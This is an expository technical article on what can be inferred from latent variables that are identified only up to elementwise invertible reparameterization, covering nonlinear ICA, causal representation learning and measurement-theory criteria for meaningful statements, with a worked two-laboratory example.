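# What Can Be Read from Latent Variables Known Only up to an Elementwise Invertible Change of Scale

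## Latent coordinates and why their scale is left open

A latent variable model is a statistical model that explains measured data by unmeasured quantities called latent variables. Psychologists have long used such models to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Newer versions replace the linear formula of the older ones with a neural network. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) give the examples of gene activity in cells, explained by biological processes, and the pixels of an image, explained by features such as content and style.

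Suppose a program draws pictures of a grey disc on a white background. For each picture, it picks two numbers, the disc's size and shade, and turns them into several thousand pixels. Let z = (z₁, z₂) be the two numbers, x the pixels and f the drawing routine, so that x = f(z). The function f is called the mixing function because a single pixel can depend on both numbers. Someone who has the pictures but not the program can fit a model to them. The fitted version of f is the decoder, and a second fitted function, the encoder, maps a picture back to its latent values. Each number the encoder assigns to a picture is a coordinate.

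Training adjusts such a model until the pictures it generates have the same distribution as the real ones. The model contains a distribution over latent values, p(z), and a rule for producing pictures from them, p(x|z), but the data constrain only their combination, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) discuss this in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* for the variational autoencoder, a widely used neural model with an encoder and a decoder. After successful training, the model's distribution over x is meaningful, but they write that the rest of what it has learned is in general "quite meaningless".

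A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a small example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 2, σ = 4 give the same chance, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. The ratio can still be estimated from the tosses. Theorists therefore usually work with a weaker notion, identifiability up to a class of maps. A model is identifiable in this sense if, whenever two versions of it fit the data distribution equally well, some map in the class turns the latents of one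 into the latents of the other.

### Independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) adds the assumption that the latent variables are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. Engineers use it to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. In the linear version, the data are x = Az + μ, where z contains the sources, A is a matrix and μ is a constant offset. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes what no method can recover from such data. One can double a source and halve its column of A, reorder the sources along with their columns, or move a constant from a source into the offset, all without changing the data. If several sources are normally distributed, one can also rotate them, once suitably standardized, without changing their joint distribution, so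 the data cannot separate them from one another. When A is square and invertible, there is no noise and at most one source is normal, the sources can be recovered except for their order and each one's unit, zero point and sign. Practitioners commonly set every source's variance to one, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as "a mere convention".

If f can be any smooth invertible function, not just a linear one, the ambiguity is much greater. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that without limits on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. The reason lies in a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, which a growth chart can illustrate.

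A child's age and height depend strongly on each other. We can keep age and replace height with the child's percentile among children of the same age, which a paediatrician reads off a growth chart. At every age these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the percentile carries no information about age. Age and percentile are therefore independent components, and the mixing function that recovers the data from them exactly keeps age and uses the chart to convert age and percentile back to height.

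Nothing singles out this pair. One could begin with height and take the percentile of age among children of equal height. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) observes that the order of the measured variables is arbitrary and that a new order gives a different solution. One could also begin with a blend, say age plus a tenth of height, and take the percentile of height among children with the same blend value. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, any such blend can pass for an independent component. One can even reshape the resulting variables to match the distributions of the true latents exactly without recovering the latents themselves. A model of the disc pictures could fit perfectly even if its coordinates mixed size and shade.

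Independence leaves latent variables undetermined in two ways, one much more serious than the other. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) distinguish them in *Independent Component Analysis*. If two variables are independent, then any function of one is independent of any function of the other, so age in months or the logarithm of age would serve as well as age. This changes the scale of each variable without mixing it with the others. The more serious problem is that variables can be mixed with each other and remain independent. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) accordingly calls a change of scale within each variable "trivial compared to the fundamental nonuniqueness of nonlinear ICA".

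### What a time stamp or a label adds

The growth-chart argument assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. In a second population, where children grow early and stop early, the younger children have high percentiles on the old chart and the older ones do not. Percentile now depends on age, which shows that the decomposition was false. Far fewer false decompositions yield independent components in many populations at once.

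The modern theorems rely on this. Besides x, they use an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a time index, an environment label or an experimental condition. The latents are independent of each other given u, but their distributions change with u. In the disc example, u could be the day the program drew the picture, with a different spread of sizes and shades each day.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for a simple family of distributions. On day τ, the log-density of latent i is bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(τ) qᵢ(zᵢ), up to a constant. The functions bᵢ and qᵢ are the same every day, and only the weight λᵢ(τ) changes. The log-density of a picture is the sum of these terms plus a correction for the way f stretches space. Subtracting the log-density of the same picture on a reference day removes the bᵢ terms and the correction, because neither depends on the day. This leaves a sum of the qᵢ(zᵢ), each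 multiplied by the change in its weight since the reference day. These changes are unknown, but they depend only on the day, not on the picture. The mixing function f enters this sum only through its inverse, which gives the picture's latent values zᵢ.

A rival model has q-functions, weights and latent values of its own, but if it fits equally well, its sum must equal the true one for every picture and every day. With more days than latents, and enough variety among them, one can solve these equations. The rival's q-functions then turn out to be linear combinations of the true ones. Getting rid of the linear mixing takes a further condition. Khemakhem and colleagues state it informally as the exclusion of families in which, roughly, only the mean moves. Their result, for the noise-free case with one such function per latent, is

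Tᵢ∗(zᵢ∗) = Tⱼ(zⱼ)

Here the star marks the true model, T is the function written q above, and j is the position of the i-th true latent in the learned list. Each learned coordinate now corresponds to one true latent variable, so size no longer mixes with shade. The remaining freedom is the order of the list and, wherever the functions T are invertible, an elementwise reparameterization, which applies an unknown invertible function to each coordinate separately. Khemakhem and colleagues remark that this freedom "may be inconsequential in many applications". They do not list the applications, and whether the remark holds depends on what one wants to claim about the coordinate.

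Identifiability results now often stop at recovery up to order and invertible scalar functions, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the commonly used notions of identifiability. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate learned representations, uses as its standard example a learned coordinate that equals the cube of the true one. This kind of recovery doesn't always require auxiliary variables. According to *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), existing work on nonlinear ICA relies either on distributions that change with time or domain, or on constraints on the mixing function.

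### Why more data do not restore the scale

One might hope that a larger data set or a sharper proof would remove the last ambiguity too. For a model with a flexible decoder and flexible latent distributions neither can, and the reason fits on one line. Let φ be any elementwise reparameterization. Then

f(z) = (f∘φ⁻¹)(φ(z))

On the right, the latent values are φ(z), and the decoder first applies φ⁻¹ and then draws the picture as before, so every picture is unchanged. The distribution of the latents must change too. If w = φ(z) for a single coordinate, the density of w is p(φ⁻¹(w)) multiplied by the absolute slope of φ⁻¹ at w. The two models then give every possible data set the same probability, so no data set is evidence for one over the other.

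The disc's size can be measured by its radius, its area or the logarithm of its radius. A decoder that takes the radius as input draws a circle of that radius, while a decoder that takes the area converts it to a radius first. Both draw the same pictures, so it is impossible to tell from the pictures which decoder made them.

The auxiliary variable helped rule out mixing, but it does not help fix the scale. Latents that are independent on each day remain independent when each latent's scale is changed separately, so the new model still meets the original assumption. This argument holds only if the modeller allows both the altered decoder and the altered latent distribution. Requiring a linear decoder, for example, fixes part of the scale by assumption, because f∘φ⁻¹ is usually nonlinear and most choices of φ are therefore excluded.

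### Latents that cause one another

Latent variables are often dependent. The drawing program might make large discs darker, so that size influences shade. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) treat latents of this sort. Each latent variable Vᵢ in their model is a function of its direct causes among the other latents and its own random disturbance Uᵢ, and the disturbances are independent of each other. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph G without cycles. The observations are X = f(V), where f is a diffeomorphism onto its image, meaning it is invertible and smooth in both directions.

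A single set of independent draws cannot identify the latents or the arrows between them, because a model with independent components and no arrows fits just as well. That model takes the disturbances as its components, and its mixing function first computes the latents from them and then computes the data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore use data from several environments that differ by interventions. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and draws its value from a new distribution. In the disc program, a perfect intervention on shade would choose it at random without regard to size.

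With two latents, ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. For any number of latents, a pair of distinct perfect interventions on each variable is enough. The analyst need not know which variable each intervention targeted but, in the general case, must know which data sets form a pair. Both theorems also require technical conditions, including smooth densities that are positive everywhere and interventions that change the distributions sufficiently.

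"Enough" has an exact meaning here. Write a candidate solution as an encoder h together with a graph G. Two solutions are equivalent, in symbols (h₁, G₁) ~ (h₂, G₂), if

h₂ = P∘φ∘h₁ and G₂ = π(G₁)

where φ is an elementwise diffeomorphism, π is a reordering of the variables that carries the arrows of one graph onto the arrows of the other, and P is the matrix that reorders the coordinates to match. In words, the two encoders agree on which variables there are and on what causes what, and they may disagree on the scale of every one of them. When the graph has no arrows, any reordering is allowed and the definition reduces to the one from nonlinear ICA.

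Proposition 3.1 of the same paper shows that further interventions cannot shrink this class. If a representation is equivalent to the true one, then for every intervention on some of the true latents, there is an intervention on the corresponding learned coordinates, equal in number, that produces the same distribution of observations.

Suppose an experimenter intervenes on size, drawing it uniformly from the range 1 to 10. An analyst whose coordinate b is the natural logarithm of size sees the same pictures and also describes an intervention on one variable, in which b is drawn from the range 0 to 2.30 with density eᵇ/9. The two descriptions are equally simple by the measure that matters for the theorem, the number of variables intervened on. The experimenter could settle which scale was used by telling the analyst the sizes set on the machine, but that information comes from outside the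 pictures.

### Two laboratories

Two laboratories fit models to the same collection of disc pictures. Both models reproduce the distribution of the pictures equally well, and both have a coordinate that follows the size of the disc and nothing else. For five of the images the encoders give these values:

| Image | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 |
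| 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.30 |

Laboratory B's values are the natural logarithms of laboratory A's. A's values are all positive, and the logarithm is smooth and invertible on the positive numbers, so the two models differ only by an elementwise reparameterization. B's decoder exponentiates the coordinate and then applies A's decoder. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, and because both models generate the same pictures, no picture can favor one over the other.

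Laboratory A reports that image 5 has two and a half times the value of image 4. Laboratory B's values for images 5 and 4 are 2.30 and 1.39, a ratio of about 1.7, so B cannot confirm A's ratio. B can confirm A's other report, that image 5 has the highest value of the five.

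## Establishing which transformations remain possible

Laboratory B can confirm laboratory A's ranking only because the logarithm is an increasing function. A different invertible map might have changed the ranking too. So before drawing any conclusion from a coordinate, one has to establish exactly which maps the relevant theorem allows.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give a general way to do this. Suppose two models with decoders f_a and f_b fit the data equally well. To translate a latent value from the first model to the second, decode it with f_a and then encode the resulting picture with the inverse of f_b:

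φ = f_b⁻¹∘f_a

If all permitted decoders are invertible and have the same set of outputs, this is the only map that links the two models, apart from differences on a set of probability zero. It must come from two permitted decoders and turn one permitted latent distribution into another.

Comparing factor analysis with linear ICA shows how much the second requirement matters, since both have linear decoders. Factor analysis fixes the latents as independent standard normal variables. Doubling a latent would change its variance, so the model excludes it, but a rotation leaves the distribution unchanged and remains possible. Linear ICA with non-normal sources leaves the source distributions open, so doubling a source remains possible, but rotations that mix the sources are excluded because they would make them dependent.

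These maps may be discontinuous. Suppose disc sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let φ add ½ to every size below ½ and subtract ½ from the rest. This map is invertible and keeps the sizes evenly spread, but the smallest discs now rank in the middle. Excluding such maps requires decoders that are continuous and have continuous inverses, which makes φ continuous too. Theorems that assume the decoders are diffeomorphisms meet this condition.

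### Why order survives

A continuous invertible function φ on an interval is strictly monotone. Let s < t and s′ < t′ be any two pairs of points in the interval. If s moves steadily to s′ while t moves steadily to t′, the left point stays to the left of the right point, and neither leaves the interval. The difference φ(right) − φ(left) changes continuously and is never zero, because φ never gives two points the same value, so the difference cannot change sign. Therefore φ either keeps both pairs in order or reverses both. Since the pairs were arbitrary, φ is increasing throughout or decreasing throughout.

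Two laboratories with such a guarantee will therefore rank their images in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

Each of d coordinates can reverse separately, so there are 2^d possible orientations, which is four for size and shade and 1,024 for ten latents. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) represents the choice as a vector with an entry of +1 or −1 for each coordinate. Its theorem recovers only the bin each latent falls into, but it still recovers the order of the bins up to reversal. If the order of the coordinates is also unknown, there are d! · 2^d combinations, or eight for size and shade. Knowing the true order of two images along a coordinate is enough to orient it.

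### Gaps in the support

The proof requires the support of a latent variable, roughly the set of values it can take, to be an interval, but a support may have gaps. Suppose the program draws only small discs, with sizes from 0 to 1, and large discs, with sizes from 2 to 3. Let φ(z) = z for the small discs and φ(z) = 5 − z for the large ones. Sizes 0.5, 2.2 and 2.9 become 0.5, 2.8 and 2.1. On the support [0,1] ∪ [2,3], this map is invertible and smooth in both directions, but it is not monotone. The proof fails because sliding a pair from the small discs to the large ones would cross the gap, where φ is undefined.

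If a latent takes values only from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, requiring the decoder to be smooth from 0 to 3 does not usually help determine the order of those values. There are no data between 1 and 2, so the altered decoder can produce any pictures there. The order within each interval is still known, except that each may be separately reversed. The two intervals can also trade places, so the latent has eight possible orders, compared with two for a single interval.

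*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure of this kind. Models were trained on images of two balls that moved only up and down. In one data set the second ball was always in the bottom or top quarter of its range, which left a gap in the support. The other data set excluded only images with both balls in the upper half, so its support was L-shaped and connected. The score was based on rank correlation between the learned coordinates and the true heights, with 100 as a perfect match. Over ten runs it averaged 91.5 with the connected support and 69.5 with the gap. In the median run with the gap, each coordinate followed one ball, but the second coordinate was not a monotone function of its ball's height. The two data sets differ in more than the gap, so the gap need not account for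 the whole drop.

In the worst run on the connected data, the learned latents fell into separate pieces although the true latents did not. A continuous map cannot split a connected set, so a clear gap in a fitted coordinate means that either the latent itself has a gap or the fit is faulty. An analyst can look for such a gap without knowing any true values.

With several latents, gaps in the support can also undo the separation between them. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a support with two regions, one where both latents are at most 0 and one where both are at least 1. A coordinate can follow the first latent in one region and the second in the other, so that within each region it still depends on only one latent.

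Even a connected support is not always enough. In another of their examples, the support is connected, but the points whose second coordinate equals −0.5 form two separate parts. The true second latent is 0.625 at a point in one part and about 0.607 at a point in the other, so the coordinate value −0.5 corresponds to two values of the latent. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) excludes this with a condition it calls aligned-connectedness, which requires that, for every latent (or block of latents), the points that share a value of it form a connected set. A box-shaped support always meets this condition. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), for example, assumes bounded latents whose percentiles can occur in every combination, which makes the support a box up to an elementwise reparameterization. For the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues, which sum a separate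 image for each object, a connected support is enough given their other assumptions.

### Discrete latents

Continuity does not restrict how a latent with finitely many values can be transformed, because there is nothing between the values. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) prove in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that, under their conditions, the remaining maps can only reorder coordinates that have the same number of levels and relabel the levels within each coordinate. A latent with five levels can be relabelled in 120 ways. Its coordinate shows which observations share a level, but not which level is higher.

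The main application is educational testing, where each latent records whether a student has mastered a skill. Three skills give eight possible states. The first step of the proof leaves every permutation of these states possible, 40,320 in all. The next step adds conditions on which questions depend on which skills, chiefly that no skill's set of questions contains another's. This leaves 48 permutations, which combine six orders of the skills with eight ways to swap "mastered" and "not mastered". A monotonicity assumption then removes the swaps by requiring the predicted response to a question to be higher for students who have every skill the question needs than for those who lack at least one. An analogous assumption puts the levels in order when there are more than two.

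Zhang and colleagues consider discrete latents easier to interpret because only finitely many maps remain possible. But order is less ambiguous for a continuous latent on an interval, which has two possible orders, than for a discrete latent with five levels, which has 120. Ordering the discrete levels requires an assumption about the measurements.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) studies how to infer a finite set of unrecorded actions from recorded behaviour. If gaps split the observations into disconnected pieces, the method can identify the actions only up to a separate relabelling on each piece, so action 1 in one piece may be action 2 in another.

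### Blocks of variables

Some theorems separate groups of latents from each other but not the latents within a group. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) defines block-identifiability to mean that the learned block equals h(z_A), where z_A is the true block and h is a diffeomorphism acting on the whole block. If the block is the position of a ball in the plane, one model may encode it as height and horizontal distance, and another may use two diagonal axes or curved coordinates.

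A single coordinate of such a block does not give a meaningful order. In two or more dimensions, a diffeomorphism can move any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same number. For any list of images with distinct block values, some equally good model therefore puts them in any chosen order along its first coordinate. Two images that share a first coordinate in one model may also differ in that coordinate in another, so we can only tell whether two images agree by comparing their values for the whole block.

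Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove both kinds of guarantee in the main theorem of *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. Their model learns from images in several classes, such as sharks and turtles. It recovers each concept whose distribution depends on the class, such as having a shell, up to an invertible function of that concept alone. It recovers the remaining concepts, such as lighting, only as a block. An analyst can therefore rank images by a coordinate from the first group, but can rank them by one from the second only if further conditions hold on how those concepts affect the pixels.

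### Narrower classes

Stronger assumptions leave fewer maps. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, study the activations of language models, the numbers a model computes internally for each piece of text. They assume that activations are a linear function of latent concepts, and that each concept is a linear function of earlier and simultaneous concepts plus independent noise. Three further conditions apply:

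- The density of the latents is smooth and positive everywhere.
- Earlier latents change the distribution of later ones in sufficiently varied ways.
- The network of direct dependencies is sparse, in the sense that no neighbour of a latent is also linked to all of that latent's other neighbours.

The fitted model must also reproduce the data with as few links as possible. The latents are then identifiable up to order and scaling.

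Without linearity, the theorem that Song and colleagues build on leaves an arbitrary invertible function for each latent. If x = Az = Âẑ and both matrices are invertible on their outputs, then ẑ is a linear function of z, and a linear function that acts on each coordinate separately can only multiply it by a constant. Ratios within a coordinate are therefore meaningful, although a negative constant would still reverse its direction. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear inside and defend linearity as an approximation. Claiming that a concept is twice as active in one sentence as in another depends on that approximation, whereas ranking the two sentences requires only the other conditions.

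Affine maps, az + b with a ≠ 0, lie between these two cases and change the zero point as well as the unit. Yao and colleagues narrow elementwise identifiability to affine maps by assuming that the true mixing function and the decoder are polynomials of the same finite degree. One can then compare differences between values, but not ratios of values.

In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) reduce the freedom in each coordinate to a choice of sign. Their entropy-ordered flows are invertible neural networks whose latents follow a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate changes the picture in some direction, and training pushes these directions towards right angles with each other, which is meant to exclude rotations. After training, Galperin and Köthe sort the coordinates by how much variation in the data each explains, which fixes their order. The normal distribution fixes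 the scale. An increasing map sends each percentile of the old distribution to the same percentile of the new one, and since both distributions are standard normal, the map must be φ(z) = z. A decreasing map must be φ(z) = −z.

This scale is a convention, since the model reshapes even a skewed true variable to be normal. Galperin and Köthe aim to find features that recur when training is repeated, rather than to recover the true process behind the data, and they enforce the right angles only through a penalty. On photographs of faces, up to 150 features recurred across training runs, out of at least 2,352 coordinates. Ordinary flows trained without the penalty had no recurring features. The sign-only guarantee is therefore plausible for the features that recur, but not for every coordinate of a trained model.

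### One encoder for all data sets

So far, all the images have gone through the same encoder. Now suppose laboratory A fits its model to a collection containing image 4, and laboratory B fits its own to a separate collection containing image 5. A reports a value of 4 for image 4 and B reports 2.30 for image 5, so the smaller disc has the higher value. Each laboratory can still rank its own images, up to reversal, but the values can't be used to compare images across the two collections.

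If data set e has mixing function f_e and encoder h_e, its coordinates are φ_e(z) = h_e(f_e(z)). Values from two data sets are comparable if φ_e is the same for both. Using one encoder for both ensures this only if the mixing function is also the same. For example, if the second data set came from a different camera, the shared encoder could assign different values to discs of equal size.

Many models for several data sets assume a common mixing function. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026), the same matrix turns latents into measurements in every domain, and only the distribution of the latents changes. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) likewise keeps one invertible function across environments.

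Separate encoders can also share a scale if they are trained to agree. The framework of Yao and colleagues allows a different encoder for each kind of data, such as the readings from each of two sensors. If the sensors record the same events and training forces both encoders to give each event the same value, then h₁(f₁(z)) = h₂(f₂(z)) for every event, and the two scales are the same.

### From guarantee to scale

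The table applies to data that share a mixing function and an encoder. Otherwise it applies to each data set separately.

| Guarantee | Maps that remain | What one coordinate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Block only | Any diffeomorphism of the block | Nothing by itself; equality holds only for the whole block |
| Elementwise, possibly discontinuous | Invertible functions that may jump | Same or different |
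| Elementwise, discrete levels | Any relabelling of the levels | Same or different |
| Discrete levels with monotone measurements | Reordering of coordinates only | Ordered levels |
| Elementwise and continuous, support in pieces | Monotone on each piece; pieces may trade places | Order within each piece, up to reversal |
| Elementwise and continuous, support an interval | Strictly monotone functions | Order, up to reversal |
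| Affine | az + b, a ≠ 0 | Ratios of differences |
| Scaling | az, a ≠ 0 | Ratios of values |
| Sign only | z or −z | Values, up to sign |

To find the right row, check the theorem's assumptions and the fitted model:

- Are the decoder and its inverse continuous?
- Is the support connected, and does the fitted coordinate have gaps?
- Does the latent take continuous or discrete values?
- Does the theorem identify this coordinate by itself or only as part of a block?
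- Did one encoder produce all the values, from data with one mixing function?
- Which end of the coordinate counts as high, and what fixes that choice?
- If there are two fitted models, which coordinate of one corresponds to which coordinate of the other?

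## Testing whether a statement survives a change of scale

An analyst who knows which maps remain possible can test any claim about a coordinate against them. Measurement theorists, who study what numbers can represent, worked out this idea for ratings, temperatures and test scores before neural latent variable models existed.

### Two forms of the criterion

Twenty degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. So whether one day was "twice as warm" as another depends on the unit, but which day was warmer does not. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, quotes a definition from Fred Roberts, who traces it to Patrick Suppes. A transformation is admissible if the new numbers represent the objects as faithfully as the old ones did. A statement is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation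 of the scales in it. A meaningful statement can be false. For example, if Monday was colder than Tuesday, "Monday was warmer" is false in both units, so it is meaningful.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a criterion for fitted models. They describe any use of a model as a task with two parts. A selection function s picks points in the latent space, usually by encoding some images, and an output function t computes an answer from them. Let θ be the fitted model, meaning its decoder and latent distribution, and let x be the data. The task is identifiable if

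t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

for all data x and any two models θ and θ′ that fit equally well. Two research groups with different but equivalent models would then reach the same conclusion.

The criteria of meaningfulness for claims and identifiability for tasks agree. A claim about a coordinate can be turned into a task that selects the coordinate's values for the images mentioned and outputs "true" or "false". An admissible transformation links any two equally good models, and every admissible transformation takes the fitted model to an equally good one. The task therefore gives the same output for all equally good models exactly when the claim keeps its truth value under every admissible transformation. Conversely, a task that outputs a number is identifiable exactly when every claim that the output has a particular value, such as 0.7, is meaningful.

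The criterion concerns what the fitted coordinate can support, so it still applies if the discs have real radii and one is two and a half times as wide as another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) goes further and treats "ground-truth" variables only as reference points for stating which distinctions one can recover. The criterion does not require this view. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, prove that if two possibilities are equally likely and produce the same distribution of observations, even the best rule for telling them apart is wrong half the time. If the two laboratories' scales are equally likely, choosing between them is such a case.

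### Invariant and equivariant quantities

Some quantities change with the scale and are still safe to use. The median of laboratory A's values, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, is 3, and the median of laboratory B's values is 1.10. Both medians belong to image 3, so the laboratories agree on which image is in the middle. A quantity T is equivariant if T(φ(z)) = φ(T(z)), which means that φ transforms it in the same way as the data and it still corresponds to the same observation. It is invariant if T(φ(z)) = T(z). The rank of image 3, counting from the lowest value, is 3 in both laboratories and is invariant under increasing maps.

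The mean's position among the images can change with the scale. A's mean is 4, the value of image 4, while B's is 1.096, just below the value of image 3. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) notes that an item at the median stays there under every order-preserving transformation, but an item at the mean stays there only under linear ones.

The median can still depend on the scale when the number of images is even. For images 1 to 4, the usual formula averages the two middle values, which gives 2.5 for A and 0.90 for B. B's 0.90 corresponds to 2.45 on A's scale, so the laboratories disagree. Using the lower of the two middle values avoids this as long as the change of scale preserves order.

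Proposition 3.1 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy brings the two properties together. A task is identifiable if its selection is equivariant and its output is invariant, so that for every remaining map φ

s(φθ, x) = φ(s(θ, x)) and t(φθ, x, φ(z)) = t(θ, x, z)

where φθ is the model obtained by applying φ to the latents. Finding the median image meets both conditions. Counting the images above 3.5 does not, because the threshold stays put when the scale changes: two of A's images exceed it and none of B's do.

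The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the mean is not equivariant, but the statement that it lies between the lowest and highest values is true on every scale.

### Why ranks are all that remains

If every strictly increasing map is admissible and n images have distinct values z₁, …, zₙ, then every invariant statistic S of these values depends only on their ranks.

To prove this, let w₁, …, wₙ be any other list with the same ranks. Because the ranks match, joining the points (zᵢ, wᵢ) in order of zᵢ with straight lines gives a continuous, strictly increasing function φ. If φ must also be smooth, we can start with a constant positive slope, small enough that φ rises too little between each pair of neighbouring points, and add a smooth bump of extra slope inside each gap to supply the rest of the rise.

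Since zᵢ and wᵢ have the same rank, φ(zᵢ) = wᵢ for every image. Invariance then gives

S(w) = S(φ(z)) = S(z)

Lists with the same ranks therefore get the same value of S, so S depends only on the ranks. Conversely, increasing maps leave ranks unchanged, so every function of the ranks is invariant. This also holds when there are ties, because an invertible map keeps equal values equal and different values different.

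The lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have the same ranks, so no invariant statistic can distinguish them or show that A's image 5 lies far from the others. Some statistics, such as the skewness of a histogram, ignore which image is which. An invariant statistic of this kind has the same value for every list of five different numbers, because each list contains the ranks 1 to 5 once each. The ranks are informative only when combined with other data, such as what the images show, which group each belongs to, or a second coordinate. The proof extends to these cases, with the other data held fixed while φ changes the coordinate and, if there are several coordinates, a separate φ for each.

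According to Jiao and colleagues, who describe the general pattern as standard, a task is identifiable exactly when it gives the same answer for all states that the observations cannot distinguish. Its answer then depends only on a state's class, meaning the set of states indistinguishable from it. Here, lists of five different values fall into 120 classes, one for each possible ranking.

If decreasing maps are also admissible, rank r can become n + 1 − r, so each ranking merges with its reverse and 60 classes remain. "Image 5 has the highest value" no longer survives, but "image 5 is at one end" and "image 3 lies between images 2 and 4" do. Allowing reversal loses only the direction of the order, because knowing which image lies between the other two in every set of three determines the order up to reversal.

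### Running the test

The theorem suggests a procedure for checking a claim about a coordinate that is known up to a monotone map:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that is either true or false.
2. List the numbers it uses and where each one comes from. Look especially for fixed thresholds, differences, ratios and averages.
3. Replace the coordinate by its logarithm, its exponential and its negative, and repeat the whole calculation each time.
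4. If the verdict never changes, look for a proof that no admissible map can change it.

The calculation in step 3 should start from the raw coordinate, before any standardizing or clipping. If some values are zero or negative, a constant can be added to make them all positive before taking logarithms. Large values can be divided by a constant before exponentiating. Both adjustments are admissible because they are invertible changes of scale. If the guarantee allows a smaller set of maps, the test maps should come from that set. For example, if only affine maps remain, it doesn't matter whether the verdict changes under the logarithm.

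A single change of verdict is enough to show that the coordinate does not support the claim. Laboratory A's ratio of two and a half fails in this way, since the logarithm turns it into 1.7. Passing the test is weaker evidence. Consider the claim "image 4 is closer to image 3 than to image 5":

| Coordinate | Distance from image 4 to image 3 | Distance from image 4 to image 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
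| z (laboratory A) | 1 | 6 | True |
| log z (laboratory B) | 0.29 | 0.92 | True |
| eᶻ | 34.5 | 21,972 | True |
| −z | 1 | 6 | True |
| 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.029 | 0.018 | False |

The claim holds in all three recomputations but fails in a fourth, which uses the logistic function and so squeezes large values together. A claim can pass every test map on a list and still fail on another. The rank theorem settles the question without a search through maps. The values 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 have the same ranks as A's values, but they put image 4 closer to image 5.

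The statement "image 4 lies between images 3 and 5" also passes, and this time there is a proof. An increasing φ gives φ(3) < φ(4) < φ(10), and a decreasing φ reverses both inequalities, so image 4 stays in the middle either way.

When a variable has only a few ordered levels, an analyst can sometimes check every change of scale. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) describes a clinical trial that recorded responses as none, mild, moderate or severe. To test whether two factors interacted, an analyst can score "none" as 0 and "severe" as 1, then try every ordered pair of values between 0 and 1 for the two middle levels. This covers all increasing scorings, because changing the zero point or the unit does not affect whether there is an interaction.

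Retraining the model is another check. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained models from scratch several times on the same gene-activity data. The clusters of cells were similar across runs, but the distances between cell types changed considerably. Retraining can also reveal mixing between coordinates, which a change of formula cannot. But runs with the same architecture and settings may end up with similar scales, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a statement survives a change of scale.

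### The dispute over Stevens's rule

The best-known version of the invariance criterion is a rule about which statistics one may use. Stevens proposed it after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. He defined four types of scale by the transformations that leave each intact, and listed the statistics that each type permits:

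| Scale | Transformations | Statistics added at this level | Corresponding guarantee for a coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Number of cases, mode, contingency correlation | Invertible functions that may jump, or relabelled levels |
| Ordinal | Increasing functions | Median, percentiles | Monotone functions, orientation known |
| Interval | ax + b, a > 0 | Mean, standard deviation, ordinary correlation, rank-order correlation | Affine functions, orientation known |
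| Ratio | ax, a > 0 | Coefficient of variation | Scaling, orientation known |

A coordinate known up to a monotone map is thus slightly weaker than an ordinal scale until someone fixes its orientation. In the table, Stevens reserved rank-order correlation for interval scales because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced. This conflicts with his own criterion, since the correlation is computed from the ranks alone and no increasing map can change it.

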